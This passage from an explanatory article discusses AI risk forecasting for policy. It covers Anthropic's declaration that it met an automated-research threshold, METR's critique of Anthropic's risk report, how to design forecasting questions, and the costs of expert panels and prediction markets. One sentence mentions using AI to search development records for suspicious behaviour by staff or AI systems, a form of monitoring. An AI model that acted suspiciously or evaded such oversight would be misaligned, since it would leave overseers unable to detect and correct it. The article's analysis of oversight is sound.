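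The declaration has had few visible consequences so far. Williams and Freund explain that meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue goals from its published safety plan, though Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. The goals include keeping central records of important AI development work and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic said in November that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

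The declaration may have been easier to make because its consequences were mild. Anthropic argued in February that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because the admission would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Companies may delay an announcement that has severe consequences, but making the consequences milder may mean that the announcement achieves little. Regulators could reduce this problem by having an independent body decide when a company has reached a threshold.

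Outsiders also can't score the forecast behind Anthropic's decision. The company hasn't said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts about future models, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could give METR dated forecasts now and publish them a year later, when they would be less useful to competitors.

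In May, an independent review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Six months later, Anthropic based its declaration on that possibility.

### Writing the questions and recording the reasons

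Researchers often choose forecasting questions from earlier academic work. At the June conference, Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said they should start with what policymakers want to know. For example, an official deciding on the $1 billion precaution should ask how much of the risk it would remove and whether the risk is above 1%, as well as for a general forecast. Someone else should judge how the questions turned out, because the official has a stake in the policy.

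Forecasters need to give their answers as numbers. Tetlock told the same conference that experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" for anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. An official whose threshold for acting is a 50% chance can't use such a phrase to decide whether to act.

Forecasts also go out of date. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow almost threefold in six months. Anthropic's policy requires a new risk report every three to six months, and its August report was out of date by November. A government could ask its panel for new forecasts every quarter, and again immediately after events it has listed in advance, such as a model passing a warning level.

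Reasons can matter more to officials than probabilities. The superforecaster Michael Story, quoted by IFP, says that during the Covid-19 pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found that some of the most useful material he circulated in government was explanations of how the virus spread, rather than forecasts. Understanding how a disease spreads can help an official think of new ways to stop it, but a forecast of next month's cases doesn't.

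IFP recommends that officials put probabilities in their memos, track how accurate those probabilities were, and poll colleagues anonymously. Anonymous polls help because junior staff may not want to contradict a minister in a meeting. It would also help to record what evidence would change each forecast and the decision that followed from it. Reviewers could then tell whether a bad result came from a poor forecast, a poor decision or bad luck.

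### What panels and markets cost

At the rates the Forecasting Research Institute pays its standing panel, a survey costs up to about $73,000 if all 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public reply. Nine surveys, the number it ran in the first year, would cost about $655,000, plus prizes and staff. A panel of 25 superforecasters would cost about $2,100 per survey at the same rates, and the Good Judgment Project got accurate forecasts from 24 to 28 superforecasters.

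A government that wanted a market on an obscure question could pay for a market maker. Under Hanson's rule, if shares pay $100 and the price starts at $50, the most the sponsor can lose is

100 × b × ln 2

With b at 250, the Good Judgment Project's setting, the maximum loss is about $17,300 per question. The money goes to traders who move the price towards the right answer. Setting b at 25 would cut the maximum loss to $1,730, but the price would be easier to manipulate because traders would need only a tenth as much money to move it by the same amount.

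This spending is worthwhile only if a better forecast could change the decision. Suppose the planner considering the $1 billion precaution thinks the superforecasters and the experts are equally likely to be right.

1. If the planner takes the precaution without learning more, it prevents an expected loss of $1.69 billion, a net gain of $690 million.
2. If the planner first learns that the experts are right, the precaution brings a net gain of $2 billion.
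3. If the planner first learns that the superforecasters are right, the planner does nothing and gains nothing.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are equally likely, so the average gain from knowing the answer first is $1 billion.
5. Finding out who is right is therefore worth $310 million.

A $655,000 panel would pay for itself if it had even a 0.2% chance of settling the question in time. The same information would be worth nothing for deciding on the $100 million precaution, because the planner should take that precaution whoever is right.
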